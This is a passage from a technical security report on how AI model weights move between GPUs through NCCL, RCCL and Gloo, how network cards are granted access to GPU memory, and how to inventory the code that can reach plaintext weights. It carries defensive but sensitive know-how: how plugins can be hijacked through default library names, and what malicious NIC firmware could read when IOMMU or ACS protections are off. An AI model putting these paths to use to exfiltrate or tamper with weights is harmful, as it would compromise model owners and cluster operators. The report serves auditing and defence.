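With GPUDirect RDMA, the CPU doesn't have to touch the weights, but in the design above it still controls the transfer. The proxy thread registers the staging buffer with the network card, reads the clear-to-send message, and posts a request to the card specifying which memory to send to which address. Any other code in the process could post its own requests for the same memory.

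CPU code can also read GPU memory directly. *GPU-Initiated Communication* (2026) describes GDRCopy, which proxy-based transfers rely on to give the CPU fast load and store access to GPU memory. A program that has mapped GPU memory this way can read the weights with ordinary memory instructions.

### What has changed since version 2.19.1

The biggest change is that NCCL can now skip the staging buffers. AMD's *User Buffer Registration* describes how an application registers its own memory so that the library can send from it and receive into it without an internal copy. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.20.3* added this for sends and receives over the network, and NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.24.3* extended it to copy operations between machines, such as all-gather, that use the ring or tree algorithm.

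A job uses this path only if the program registers its buffers, either explicitly or through CUDA Graphs (recorded sequences of GPU work), and every rank in the group passes registered buffers. According to NVIDIA's reference, NCCL by default won't register memory from `cudaMalloc`, the traditional way to allocate GPU memory. Many jobs therefore probably still use staging buffers.

Zero-copy transfers create fewer plaintext copies, but they give the network card access to more plaintext at once. A staging buffer exposes a few megabytes per channel, while a registered application buffer can expose a GPU's whole shard for as long as it stays registered.

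He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-SM NCCL*, describe a design that goes further. It moves data without using the GPU's compute units (streaming multiprocessors, or SMs), which training needs for other work. All the GPUs in a group register their buffers together and learn each other's addresses at that point, so there is no clear-to-send message during the transfer. Between machines, it works like this:

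1. The main CPU thread writes a descriptor, which names the source buffer and the destination, into a queue in host memory.
2. Once earlier GPU work has finished, the GPU sets a "ready" flag.
3. The proxy thread sees the flag, posts the RDMA write, and sets a "done" flag when the transfer completes.

The weights can go straight from one GPU's memory to another's, but the instructions for moving them are in host memory, where an attacker with root could try to change them.

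He and colleagues tested the design in Megatron-LM, a training framework, by registering the whole pool of parameter and gradient buffers and using the design for FSDP's all-gathers of weights. With eight GPUs per machine, it reached 503 GB/s on four machines and 436 GB/s on eight, while NCCL's older method reached at most 372 GB/s. It sped up FSDP training by up to 3.5% but slowed some jobs in which the CPU was the bottleneck. The tests used NCCL 2.32.3 with some unreleased additions. Neither method is always faster, so operators will probably run both.

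The new all-gather also changes what a network tap would collect. In its simplest form, each GPU sends its shard directly to the GPU in the same position in every other machine, and the receiving GPUs then share the data locally. In the earlier 70-billion-weight example, each machine would send its own eighth of the model seven times, or 122.5 GB per pass. A tap on a machine's outgoing traffic would collect only that eighth, but the incoming traffic would contain the rest. He and colleagues found that ring and pipelined versions work better for large messages on many machines. In a ring, machines forward each other's shards, so the outgoing traffic would again include other parts of the model.

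#### Transfers that the GPU starts

NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.28.7* introduced GPU-Initiated Networking (GIN), an experimental feature that lets a GPU kernel start network transfers. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) describes two versions. In one, called GDAKI, the GPU gives work directly to the network card. In the other, the GPU puts its request in a queue, and a dedicated CPU proxy thread still has to pass it on. GDAKI needs an NVIDIA ConnectX-6 Dx or newer network card, while the proxy version works with any card that supports GPUDirect RDMA.

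*Eliminating Hidden Serialization in Multi-Node Megakernel Communication* (2026) reports that most production networks use the proxy route for these transfers. That share may fall, since NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* added a direct version for Amazon's network hardware.

Even with GDAKI, CPU code creates the queues and registers the memory. After that, the GPU can start transfers without a CPU thread handling each one, so a tool that watches only the proxy thread would miss them.

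NCCL 2.30.7 also added "optimized weight transfer APIs" to the repository's contributed code. Some jobs may therefore return to NCCL for the reinforcement-learning updates that many systems send through Mooncake or NIXL.

### Transfers inside one machine

Between GPUs in the same machine, NCCL tries NVLink first, then direct GPU-to-GPU transfers over PCIe. If each GPU has its own process, the data usually passes through a staging buffer in GPU memory. If one process controls both GPUs, NCCL can copy directly from source to destination. Neither method puts the weights in host memory.

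NCCL uses shared host memory when direct transfers are unavailable or slow, which often happens when the GPUs are attached to different CPUs. One process writes the weights into a shared memory segment, and the other reads them. An operator can avoid this by setting `NCCL_SHM_DISABLE`, but NCCL then sends the data over the network between the two CPU sockets. That might keep the weights out of host memory if GPUDirect RDMA works on both sides, but it puts them on the network cards.

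On some machines with two CPUs, NCCL can also choose on its own to route data from the first GPU to its network card, on to the other network card and then to the second GPU. An inventory based on the assumption that transfers inside a machine never reach a network card would miss this route.

Weights can also sit briefly in the memory of a GPU that is neither the sender nor the intended receiver. With a method called PXN, a GPU sending through a distant network card first passes its data over NVLink to a GPU close to that card. The default setting always uses PXN for send and receive operations, and collects data from all the machine's GPUs on an intermediate GPU.

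### Plugins run inside the training process

NCCL loads plugins for networks other than InfiniBand, RoCE and TCP. AMD's *Using the NCCL Net plugin API* explains that a network plugin is a shared library containing tables of pointers to its functions. NCCL loads the library into its own process and calls those functions to send and receive data.

Plugins run inside the process without a sandbox, so they have the same access as the rest of its code, including to the weights, the rkeys and the network connections. A network plugin needs some of this access. Tuner plugins, which influence the choice of algorithm, and profiler plugins, which record performance, don't need to read the weights but could.

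If `NCCL_NET_PLUGIN` is not set, NCCL looks for a library called `libnccl-net.so` and loads it if it finds one. The tuner, profiler and environment plugins have similar default names. Anyone who can put a file with one of these names where the system looks for libraries can run code in the process that holds the weights. Setting a plugin's variable to `none` stops NCCL from loading that type of plugin. NVIDIA documents this value for the network and environment plugins.

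NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.27.3* added support for loading several network plugins at once, so finding one expected plugin doesn't rule out others. Cloud providers use plugins widely. For example, Google Cloud ships its own network plugin, gIB, and a profiler plugin, CoMMA. A customer who uses them has the provider's code in the same process as the weights, even if the customer wrote everything else.

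NCCL reads settings from `/etc/nccl.conf` and from a file in the user's home directory, or another file specified by `NCCL_CONF_FILE`. Someone who can edit these files may be able to change the path the weights take without modifying the program.

### How RCCL differs

Because RCCL follows NCCL closely, most of the path above should apply to AMD GPUs. Hu and colleagues did not examine RCCL, but AMD's reference lists the same 4 MiB default buffer and the same settings for GPUDirect RDMA and shared memory.

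RCCL looks for a network plugin called `librccl-net.so` instead of `libnccl-net.so`. AMD's reference still lists `libnccl-gin.so` as the default name for GPU-initiated networking plugins and `libnccl-rma.so` for one-sided transfer plugins, so a search for files that start with "librccl" would miss some of the libraries RCCL can load. RCCL also reads up to three configuration files of its own, including `/var/run/rccl.conf`, which platform or machine set-up tools generate.

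Sources differ on whether RCCL always needs a CPU proxy thread. *SigmaTrace* (2026) says RCCL currently relies on proxy threads for network operations. AMD's reference lists two options for GPU-initiated networking, one with a proxy and one that uses AMD's rocSHMEM library to reach the network card from the GPU. Both accounts could be right if ordinary collectives still use the proxy and only programs written for the newer interface avoid it. An operator should check which version a job uses.

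### How Gloo differs

Gloo's collectives run on the CPU and don't use a GPU kernel to fill a staging buffer. CPU threads add and copy the numbers in host memory. If a PyTorch program gives Gloo data from a GPU, PyTorch generally copies it to host memory, runs the collective there and copies the result back.

Gloo processes publish their addresses in a shared store and then connect to each other directly. Gloo usually uses TCP, so the data is visible to the kernel unless the job uses the InfiniBand transport.

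Weights that go through Gloo are normally readable in host memory on every participating machine. PyTorch uses Gloo by default for data in host memory, so a program that moves weights there and then gathers them from several machines to assemble a checkpoint may send the whole model through Gloo without anyone choosing Gloo.

### Find out which path a running job takes

The quickest check is to read NCCL's log. Setting `NCCL_DEBUG` to `INFO` makes NCCL print set-up details, and `NCCL_DEBUG_SUBSYS` selects the topics. The default topics cover initialisation, the start-up exchange and settings. Adding `NET` covers the network, `P2P` and `SHM` cover transfers inside the machine, `GRAPH` and `TUNING` cover the choice of route and protocol, and `REG` covers memory registration. RCCL uses the same variable names.

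Since version 2.22, NCCL opens connections when a collective first needs them, so the log has to extend into the first training steps. It should also cover every machine, because hardware and settings can differ between machines.

NCCL typically prints a line for each connection, with the word "via" before the route:

| The log line contains | Path | Where the weights go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `NET/IB` and `GDRDMA` | RDMA with GPUDirect | GPU memory, except for messages that use LL |
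| `NET/IB` without `GDRDMA` | RDMA through a staging buffer | Host memory |
| `NET/Socket` | TCP | Host memory and the operating system's kernel |
| `P2P` | Direct between GPUs | GPU memory |
| `SHM` | Shared memory | Host memory |
| Another name after `NET/` | A network plugin | Depends on the plugin |

The exact wording varies between versions. For instance, the old RCCL code in Debian's *model.cpp* prints "via direct shared memory" for the shared-memory path. Google Cloud's documentation shows a plugin's initialization line, which begins "NET/gIB : Initializing gIB".

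NCCL logs send and receive connections on separate lines, and both need checking because one side can use GPUDirect RDMA while the other goes through host memory. A `GDRDMA` label doesn't rule out LL for small messages. The `NCCL_PROTO` setting can exclude LL, but NVIDIA discourages using it unless a protocol bug is suspected.

Environment variables don't show every NCCL setting. Some settings can come from configuration files, and the program can choose others itself, including the network and the zero-SM mode. NCCL 2.31.2 added a diagnostic that checks whether the `NCCL_` environment variables match across the job. On Linux, `/proc/<pid>/maps` lists the libraries the training process has loaded, which helps in finding unexpected plugins.

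All of these checks assume that the process has not been compromised, since a compromised one can write false log lines. Counters outside the process give some independent evidence. If a job's logs show InfiniBand but the traffic counters on the InfiniBand ports barely move while ordinary network traffic grows, the job is probably using TCP. But port counters can't distinguish GPUDirect RDMA from RDMA through host memory, because the same bytes leave the network card in both cases.

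## How a NIC is given access to GPU memory

When a program registers its GPU buffers for GPUDirect RDMA, the GPU driver and the kernel's RDMA code give the NIC the addresses of that memory. Registration is the last point at which the operating system can deny access. After that, only hardware limits what the NIC can reach, and cluster operators often turn off some of the hardware's checks to gain speed.

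### What happens at registration

A PCIe device makes its memory and control registers available to the rest of the machine through a few address windows, known as BARs (base address registers). Other devices read and write through a window with the same PCIe requests they use for host memory. On NVIDIA GPUs, the window for GPU memory is BAR1. Registration puts the chosen memory behind that window and gives the NIC its location:

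1. The program asks to register a range of GPU memory and specifies the permissions it wants.
2. The GPU driver pins the pages, so that nothing can move or reuse them, and maps them into the window.
3. The kernel's RDMA layer gets the resulting bus addresses through one of two interfaces, nvidia-peermem or DMA-BUF.
4. The NIC's driver loads these addresses into a translation table, which the NIC uses to turn a position in the program's buffer into an address on the PCIe bus.
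5. The program receives a local key and an rkey.

According to NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*, pinning can take milliseconds, and the window typically maps memory in 64 KB pages. A vector of 4,096 16-bit weights takes up 8 KB, so registering it also maps 56 KB of neighbouring data into the window. A remote machine can't use the rkey to read that neighbouring data, but a device on the same PCIe bus could send requests to its addresses.

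The size of the window limits how much memory a GPU can expose at once. The smallest window in NVIDIA's guide is 256 MB, with 32 MB reserved for the driver, while some data-centre GPUs have windows of 16 GB or more. In the earlier 70-billion-weight example, each GPU stored 2.19 GB of weights. The 256 MB window could expose about a tenth of that, and a 16 GB window could expose all of it. The command `nvidia-smi -q` prints how much of the window is in use.

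### nvidia-peermem and DMA-BUF

With nvidia-peermem, the older interface, the program passes a GPU address to the ordinary registration function. The kernel first tries to pin the address as host memory, which fails. It then goes through a list of drivers, called "peer memory clients", until it finds one that can handle the address. The nvidia-peermem module is the client for NVIDIA GPUs.

Standard Linux lacks this fallback, so the operator needs either a patched kernel or MLNX_OFED, NVIDIA's package of network drivers. The patch for Ubuntu's kernel, posted by frazier (2024), in *[PATCH 1/1][Mantic] UBUNTU* at Canonical, Ubuntu's developer, adds 912 lines across 13 files. A code comment in it calls the placement of the fallback "horrible".

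DMA-BUF is Linux's general mechanism for sharing buffers between drivers. The program asks the CUDA library for a file descriptor, a number that stands for the buffer, and passes it to a separate RDMA registration function. The kernel's RDMA layer then gets the buffer's addresses from the GPU driver, using code in *umem_dmabuf.c*.

| | nvidia-peermem | DMA-BUF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RDMA code in the kernel | A patch of 912 added lines, plus the module itself | A file of 275 lines, plus the general DMA-BUF code |
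| Who maintains it | NVIDIA, and distributors that carry the patch | The Linux kernel project |
| GPU driver | Open or proprietary | Open version only |
| Who can register the memory | The process that owns it, or anyone with two secret tokens | Any process that holds the file descriptor |
| If the driver withdraws the memory | It can tell the NIC's driver to stop | Many NIC drivers ignore the request |

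DMA-BUF has the wider group of reviewers. Intel holds the copyright on the RDMA file, and Amazon's Pressman (2021), in *[SRU][jammy][PATCH 2/6] RDMA/umem* added the pinned registrations described below. Romanovsky (2026), an NVIDIA engineer, wrote the latest rules for withdrawing a buffer, and Christian König of AMD committed them. The saving in code is small, though, because both interfaces depend on the GPU driver. NVIDIA's open version of that driver has about 1.15 million lines of C in the package behind Debian's *nv.c*.

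Vendors are moving to DMA-BUF. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA and GPUDirect Storage* recommends it and calls nvidia-peermem "legacy". Ubuntu's *NVIDIA GPUDirect over Infiniband Migration Paths* deprecates the older interface from kernel 6.8 and says that a machine-learning job using DMA-BUF needs CUDA 11.7, NCCL 2.13.4 and the open GPU driver from branch 515, or later versions. GPUs of the Volta generation and older can't use DMA-BUF, and some instructions still require nvidia-peermem. Azure's *gpu drivers*, part of a guide to RDMA on Microsoft's Kubernetes service, tells users to load nvidia-peermem on every GPU machine.

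Many clusters therefore probably have both DMA-BUF and the module. According to NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting*, NCCL automatically uses DMA-BUF when it detects it, and the module is then unnecessary. Running `lsmod | grep nvidia` on each machine shows whether the module is still loaded. If no other program needs it, the operator can unload it.

AMD has equivalents for both. Its peer memory client is `kfd_peerdirect.c` in AMD's own version of the kernel driver, and it works with Ubuntu's patch. For DMA-BUF, the standard Linux kernel includes `amdgpu_dma_buf.c`, which exports AMD GPU memory. The RDMA side uses the same import code for both vendors' GPUs, so the weaknesses in that code described below also apply to AMD clusters.

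### What the kernel can refuse

The kernel can refuse a registration request because of who makes it, which memory it covers, or the path the data would have to take.

With nvidia-peermem, NVIDIA's driver normally pins GPU memory only for the process that owns it. An older method, which NVIDIA deprecated in CUDA 6.0 but still supports, uses two tokens instead. The driver lets anyone who knows both tokens map the memory, without any further check. One of the tokens is a random 64-bit number, so guessing it is impractical.

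With DMA-BUF, the RDMA code checks that the descriptor is valid but not which process created it. Linux processes can pass descriptors to each other, so a program that holds the weights can let a different program register them. This is useful when a separate process handles transfers, but a list of the processes that allocated GPU memory won't include every process that can send its contents.

The code also rejects a range that extends past the end of the shared buffer. Ordinary registration counts pinned pages against the process, which lets the kernel enforce a limit on locked memory. The DMA-BUF file has no such count, so an operator shouldn't rely on that limit to restrict GPU memory.

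The route matters because PCIe doesn't define what happens to every device-to-device request. The Linux kernel's *PCI Peer-to-Peer DMA Support* explains that the kernel always permits transfers that stay within PCIe switches. It blocks requests that would pass through the host bridge, where the PCIe tree meets the CPU, unless the hardware is on a list of known-good models. This rule only determines which mappings the kernel sets up, so it can't stop a faulty device from sending a request anyway.

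None of these checks depends on whether the memory contains weights or who will receive the rkey. The kernel receives the requested permissions, so a monitoring tool could flag GPU memory that a program opens to remote reading. The peer memory patch keeps totals of the bytes registered and released, but neither these totals nor the BAR1 figure from `nvidia-smi` shows how often a remote machine reads the memory.

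### How long the access lasts

A registration lasts until the program cancels it, the process ends or, in some cases, the program frees the memory. It often outlives the transfer. NVIDIA's guide advises libraries to leave memory pinned because pinning is slow, and describes this "lazy unpinning" as "key to a high performance RDMA implementation". A library might unpin the least recently used buffer only when total pinned memory reaches some limit. A buffer used once to transfer weights could therefore stay accessible to the NIC for the rest of the job.

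If a program frees GPU memory that is still pinned through nvidia-peermem, NVIDIA's driver calls a function supplied by the driver that pinned the memory. That function must wait for running transfers to finish and drop every reference to the pages before NVIDIA's driver unmaps them. The same can happen when a process exits early. NVIDIA also offers a "persistent" mode without this call, so the pages stay available until the driver that pinned them releases them.

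DMA-BUF counts references to each buffer. Registering a buffer with the NIC adds a reference, and cancelling the registration drops it. A program that frees its weights without cancelling the registration may therefore leave them in GPU memory, where the NIC can still read them. When the process dies, the kernel closes its files and cancels its registrations, but if another process registered the same buffer through a copy of the buffer's file descriptor, that registration survives.

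DMA-BUF also lets a GPU driver withdraw a buffer, but the pinned registrations that many NIC drivers use don't respond to the withdrawal. Debian's copy of the code, from Linux 6.17.13, rejects any NIC driver that doesn't supply a function to handle withdrawals. For pinned memory, though, the code supplies its own function, which only logs a warning.

In the discussion of Romanovsky (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/4] dma-buf*, the kernel's RDMA maintainer, Jason Gunthorpe, called the result a use-after-free, meaning that the NIC can keep using memory after its owner has taken it back. Developers had tolerated this because they believed GPU drivers withdraw pinned memory only after hardware errors. VFIO, the kernel framework that hands devices to virtual machines, refused such NIC drivers because it needs to withdraw memory much more often, including when a user triggers a device reset.

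A 2026 *dma-buf* commit to the Linux kernel added a function that lets a driver detect NIC drivers that don't support revocation and reject the registration. Gunthorpe wanted to limit the check to VFIO for now, since applying it everywhere would break widely used combinations of NICs and GPUs. Revocation support has to be added to each NIC driver separately. Moroni added it to the irdma driver in 2026, and that driver requests a reset of the whole NIC if the hardware fails to cancel a registration. Operators of other NICs can ask the vendor whether the driver supports revocation of pinned DMA-BUF memory.

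The code that releases memory has also had ordinary bugs. With some NVIDIA drivers from the R515 to R535 branches, the kernel could crash if the GPU driver withdrew memory just as the NIC's driver released it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43128 kernel* (2026) describes a bug in the DMA-BUF path that makes the kernel unpin a buffer twice if registration fails partway. Debian's 6.17.13 kernel package still contains this bug.

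### What the IOMMU checks, and what PCIe switches bypass

The IOMMU is a hardware unit that translates the addresses in a device's requests and rejects any that the kernel hasn't mapped for that device. It normally sits in the CPU, at the root of the PCIe tree.

Many GPU servers put a GPU and a NIC behind the same PCIe switch, which can pass a request straight from one to the other. The request then never reaches the CPU, so the IOMMU can't check it. Access Control Services (ACS), a set of switch features, can instead redirect device-to-device packets upstream, towards the root, according to a comment in OpenBMC's copy of the kernel file *p2pdma.c*.

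The detour uses bandwidth on links that the direct route would leave free. NVIDIA warns on its troubleshooting page of "a significant performance reduction or even a hang". For machines without virtualization, it writes, "If PCI switches have ACS enabled, it needs to be disabled." AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* also tells operators to check that ACS is off and to run a script if it isn't. For virtual machines, NVIDIA writes that "disabling ACS is not an option", and both companies recommend combining ACS with Address Translation Services (ATS).

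With ATS, the NIC asks the IOMMU to translate an address in advance, stores the answer and marks its later requests as already translated. A switch can then send these requests directly to the GPU. NVIDIA gives these ACS settings for virtual machines:

| ACS control | Effect when it is on | Setting for virtual machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source validation | Rejects requests whose sender number doesn't belong behind the port | On |
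| Translation blocking | Rejects requests that the device marked as translated | Off |
| Request redirection | Sends device-to-device requests towards the root | On |
| Completion redirection | Does the same for replies | On |
| Upstream forwarding | Sends a request on towards the root if it would otherwise go back out of the port it arrived on | On |
| Egress control | Blocks chosen routes between ports | Off |
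| Direct translated P2P | Lets requests marked as translated go straight to another device | On |

The bare-metal advice bundles together steps that give up different protections:

- **Turning off redirection** gives up the IOMMU's check on traffic between devices behind the same switch. The IOMMU can still protect host memory.
- **Running NVIDIA's script** clears the whole ACS control register on every device that has one, which also turns off source validation. The IOMMU uses the sender number in a request to decide which mappings apply, so a malicious device could pose as another and use its mappings. Source validation doesn't change the route, so an operator could try leaving it on.
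- **Disabling I/O virtualization in the BIOS**, which NVIDIA lists as another way to turn off ACS on some systems, can remove the IOMMU's protection of host memory too.

NVIDIA's GPUDirect guide goes further and says the IOMMU must be either off or in pass-through mode, which leaves addresses unchanged. In pass-through mode the IOMMU is on but gives the device access to all host memory. An auditor therefore has to find out which mode applies to the NIC, not just whether the machine's IOMMU is enabled.

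The requirement looks too strict for current systems. NVIDIA's own settings for virtual machines rely on an IOMMU that translates addresses, and its driver has included functions for mapping GPU memory into another device's address space since CUDA 8.0. An operator on bare metal should test translation mode before giving up the IOMMU's protection.

### What a NIC with malicious firmware could reach

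The following cases are inferred from the PCIe design and the Linux code, not from a published attack. They assume that an attacker fully controls the NIC's firmware, and they exclude confidential computing, which has its own rules for device access. Keys and protection domains don't help in these cases because the NIC itself makes the requests.

| Configuration | GPU memory registered with this NIC | Other GPU memory | Host memory |
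| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOMMU translates, ACS redirects, no ATS | All of it | None | Only what the kernel mapped for the NIC |
| IOMMU translates, direct device-to-device traffic | All of it | Whatever GPUs behind the same switch expose in their windows | Only what the kernel mapped for the NIC, if source validation is on |
| IOMMU translates, ATS with direct translated traffic | All of it | Probably whatever those GPUs expose | Probably all of it |
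| IOMMU off or in pass-through mode | All of it | Exposed windows at once, and the rest after taking over the host | All of it |

The IOMMU can't protect registered weights in any of these configurations, since the NIC must read them to send them. Using NCCL's staging buffers instead of registered application buffers only limits how much the NIC can read at once.

The mappings cover every process that uses the NIC, so two customers' jobs on the same machine would both be exposed. The DMA-BUF code also maps each buffer for reading and writing, whatever permissions the program requested. If a program registers GPU memory as read-only, this leaves the NIC to enforce that limit, so malicious firmware could probably alter the weights too.

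With direct device-to-device traffic, the NIC is no longer limited to its own registrations. It could read anything in the BAR1 window of a GPU behind the same switch, including memory that another process pinned for a different NIC or mapped for CPU access with GDRCopy. The GPU's control registers are in a separate window, and whether a NIC could use them to reach the rest of GPU memory depends on the GPU's own protections. Other devices behind the switch, such as storage drives, would be exposed in the same way.

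ATS works well against mistakes, because the IOMMU won't translate an address that the kernel hasn't mapped for the NIC. But malicious firmware could skip the translation request, invent an address and mark its memory request as already translated. With translation blocking off, the switch lets that request through, and IOMMUs generally accept requests marked this way from a device that has permission to use ATS. The settings recommended for virtual machines therefore confine a customer who controls only the software in the virtual machine, but probably not an attacker who has rewritten the NIC's firmware.

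With the IOMMU off or in pass-through mode, the NIC can read every copy of the weights in host memory, such as the 32 GB per training GPU in the LMSYS design. It can also write to the kernel's memory, which an attacker could use to take control of the operating system. The attacker could then use the GPU driver to control everything on the GPUs, including weights that no program registered.

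## Count the code and the vendors that can reach plaintext weights

Libraries, drivers, GPU firmware, switches and network management software could leak weights, as could a network card with rewritten firmware. To judge these parts, an operator needs a list of them, with the amount of code in each and the companies that can change it.

### A rule for what to include

A component belongs on the list if a fault or a malicious change in it could disclose plaintext weights while they move from one GPU's memory to another's. Components can reach the weights in three ways:

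- Some code touches the bytes. NCCL's GPU kernels copy weights between buffers, and Gloo's CPU threads do the same in host memory.
- Some code can direct a device to the bytes without reading them. This covers NCCL's proxy thread, verbs libraries, network plugins and the kernel's RDMA and GPU drivers.
- Firmware and hardware carry the bytes. This covers GPUs, network cards and switches.

The count should include code that only directs devices, such as a network plugin, even if that code never loads a weight. According to AMD's *Using NCCL Net Plugin*, NCCL passes the plugin the address and size of every buffer before using it for a transfer, so that the plugin can register the memory with the network card. A malicious plugin could use the same information to send a second copy of the buffer's contents somewhere else.

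Read strictly, the rule also covers all other code in the training process and the kernel, because any of it could open its own connection. Megatron-LM, for example, runs in the process that holds the weights, and *NVIDIA patches multiple flaws including critical RCE vulnerability in Apex* (BeyondMachines, 2026) lists five Megatron-LM flaws that NVIDIA fixed in March 2026. A workable compromise is to count the code that takes part in transfers and list the rest by name, such as the Python interpreter, PyTorch and other kernel modules. The operator should note beside the total that it is too low.

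### Line counts for the open components

Dated counts are scarce. In the table, "not found" means that searches found no dated count for the whole component, and "not looked up" means that no search was done, so a count may well exist.

| Component | Maintainer | Version or date | Licence | Lines of code | Runs in | Role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NCCL | NVIDIA | 2.32.3 (2026) | Open source | Not found | Training process | Touches the bytes and directs devices |
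| RCCL | AMD | Not looked up | Open source | Not looked up | Training process | Touches the bytes and directs devices |
| Gloo | PyTorch organisation | Last recorded change in December 2025 | Open source | Not looked up | Training process | Touches the bytes |
| UCX, a communication library | Open-source project | Not looked up | Open source | Not looked up | Training process | Directs devices |
| libfabric, a network library | Open-source project | Not looked up | Open source | Not looked up | Training process | Directs devices |
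| aws-ofi-nccl, Amazon's network plugin | AWS | 3 May 2025 | Apache 2.0 | 16,941 | Training process | Directs devices |
| rdma-core, which includes libibverbs | Open-source project | Not looked up | Open source | Not looked up | Training process | Directs devices |
| Linux RDMA subsystem | Linux kernel project | 6.17.13, in Debian | GPL v2 | Not found | Kernel | Directs devices |
| mlx5, the driver for NVIDIA's ConnectX cards | NVIDIA and the Linux kernel project | Not looked up | GPL v2 or BSD | Not found | Kernel | Directs devices |
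| NVIDIA's open GPU kernel modules | NVIDIA | 580.95.05 (October 2025) | MIT or GPL | About 935,000 | Kernel | Directs devices |

The licence matters here mainly because it determines whether an operator may read, change and build the code. The licence for mlx5 comes from the header of Woboq's *en_main.c*, one of the driver's source files.

#### What the plugin's count includes

The count for aws-ofi-nccl comes from *Source Code Overview*, an automated analysis of its repository. The total depends on which files go in:

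| Files counted | Lines |
| --- | --- |
| C++ code and headers | 16,518 |
| The same, plus Python, XML and packaging files (the "main" code) | 16,941 |
| The same, plus tests | 19,224 |
| The same, plus build scripts and documentation | 19,650 |

Tests add 13% to the main code. They don't normally run in production, so they don't belong in a count of trusted code. The analysis found no generated files in this repository.

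The count also leaves out the plugin's dependencies. According to AWS, building the plugin requires libfabric and hwloc, a library that detects how a machine's hardware is connected. The plugin also works with RCCL, so clusters with AMD GPUs may use it too.

#### The GPU driver is much larger

The figure of 935,000 lines comes from an unsigned blog post, *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis* (2025), and may be unreliable. It is the sum of four rounded numbers: 200,000 lines for the Linux interface, 150,000 for shared libraries, 500,000 for the core driver and 85,000 for display control. The post also lists one file at 159,862 lines but the whole module containing it at only 38,762. The larger number is probably the file's size in bytes.

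The Debian package mentioned earlier has about 1.15 million lines of C, 23% more than the post's figure. The two counts may cover different versions and files. The driver has roughly a million lines, but neither count is reliable for tracking changes between releases.

Part of the difficulty is that 1,156 of the 1,391 files in the shared libraries are headers, many of which contain constants or interface definitions with little logic. NVIDIA also uses a code generator for parts of the driver, and the post does not separate that output from handwritten code. An operator should report generated and handwritten code separately, because a reviewer may be able to check the generator instead of every line it produces.

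Most of the driver has nothing to do with RDMA. The post lists nvidia-peermem as a single file, while the module for unified memory, which moves pages between CPU and GPU memory, has 103,318 lines. The display code takes no part in transfers, but if its module is loaded, it runs with full kernel privileges and could reach the weights.

By these figures, the GPU driver has about 55 times as much code as Amazon's network plugin. Reviewing only the communication libraries would miss most of the code that could disclose weights.

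#### Avoid counting the same code twice

*Synthesizing Optimal Collective Algorithms* (2020) describes RCCL as a port of NCCL with the same core algorithms, so adding the two counts would overstate the amount of distinct code. A flaw in the shared part may affect both libraries, and a fix in one may not reach the other immediately.

Libraries also build on other libraries. According to *The Landscape of GPU-Centric Communication* (2024), UCC, an open-source library for collectives, relies on UCX for point-to-point transfers and also uses NCCL or RCCL. A job that appears to use only UCC may load these libraries too.

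#### Count the version that runs

Line counts go out of date quickly. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release Notes* (2026), dated January, goes up to version 2.29.2, and NVIDIA reached 2.32 later that year. To get a usable count, the operator can find the library that the training process actually loads, check out the matching version of the source, and run a line counter on it. The record should include the commit (the identifier of that exact version) and the rules for excluding files.

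A count of the source code applies to the running program only if the program was built from that source. NVIDIA offers official NCCL builds for download and says users don't need to build it themselves. NCCL's tests are in a separate repository, so a count of the main one excludes them. By default, a build includes code for every supported GPU generation, which makes the built file larger without adding lines to the source.

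Publishing code also doesn't ensure that many people understand it. Hu and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, wrote that NCCL's internal design "remains largely opaque" even though its source is public.

### Closed code that nobody outside can count

Some of the most powerful components have no public source, so their line counts are unknown to anyone outside the vendor.

| Closed component | Maker | What it can reach |
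| --- | --- | --- |
| CUDA's user-mode driver | NVIDIA | The process's GPU memory |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA or AMD | Probably all GPU memory |
| Network card firmware | The card's maker | At least all memory registered with the card |
| Switch firmware and the closed parts of switch operating systems | The switch's maker, or a separate software company | All unencrypted data that crosses the switch |
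| Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which manages InfiniBand networks | NVIDIA | No weights directly, but it can change the network's configuration |

Programs use NVIDIA GPUs through CUDA's user-mode driver, a closed-source library that runs inside the training process. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, added logging to the kernel drivers to see how they interact with this library. The interactions were limited mainly to initialisation, the creation of channels and keys, and memory cleanup. The important steps in moving data and starting GPU programs happened inside the library.

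Switching to the open kernel modules does not change this. NVIDIA says the user-space parts of its Linux driver are identical with either kind of kernel module. Operators often have no choice anyway, because GPUs from the Blackwell generation onward work only with the open modules.

Recent NVIDIA GPUs also do part of the driver's work on a GPU System Processor (GSP), which takes over initialisation and management tasks from the CPU. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 27. GSP Firmware*, GPUs that support GSP firmware use it by default. The open kernel modules therefore contain only part of the driver's code, because the GSP firmware is closed.

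The sizes of the binary files give a rough idea of how much closed code there is. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* puts one set of NVIDIA's files at 62 MB and the firmware folder for AMD GPUs at 80 MB. These sets cover many GPU models, so no single machine runs all of that code. File size also can't be reliably converted into lines of code, because a binary can contain data and several versions of the same program.

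According to the personal site threedots.ovh, the core file of NVIDIA's proprietary kernel driver takes up 44 MB, and the precompiled one for the open driver takes up 6.3 MB. This 86% difference doesn't measure the reduction in trusted code, because the proprietary file includes firmware for other processors on the GPU, and the open driver depends on separate GSP firmware.

Network cards raise the same problem. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Firmware Release Notes* (2026) compares the firmware's role to that of an operating system. The June release is version 28.49.1014. An inventory should record each card's firmware version, even though it can't record a line count.

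### Switches that add gradients

An ordinary switch needs to read only a packet's headers to forward it. With in-network reduction, the switch also adds the numbers in the packets, so it must be able to read them.

The four GPUs from the first example start with 1, 10, 100 and 1000 in the first position of their lists. Here, each GPU is in its own machine. In a ring, the GPUs do the additions and the switches only pass the results along. With in-network reduction, each GPU sends its number to the switch, which computes 1111 and sends it back to all four. The switch therefore has each GPU's contribution as well as the sum.

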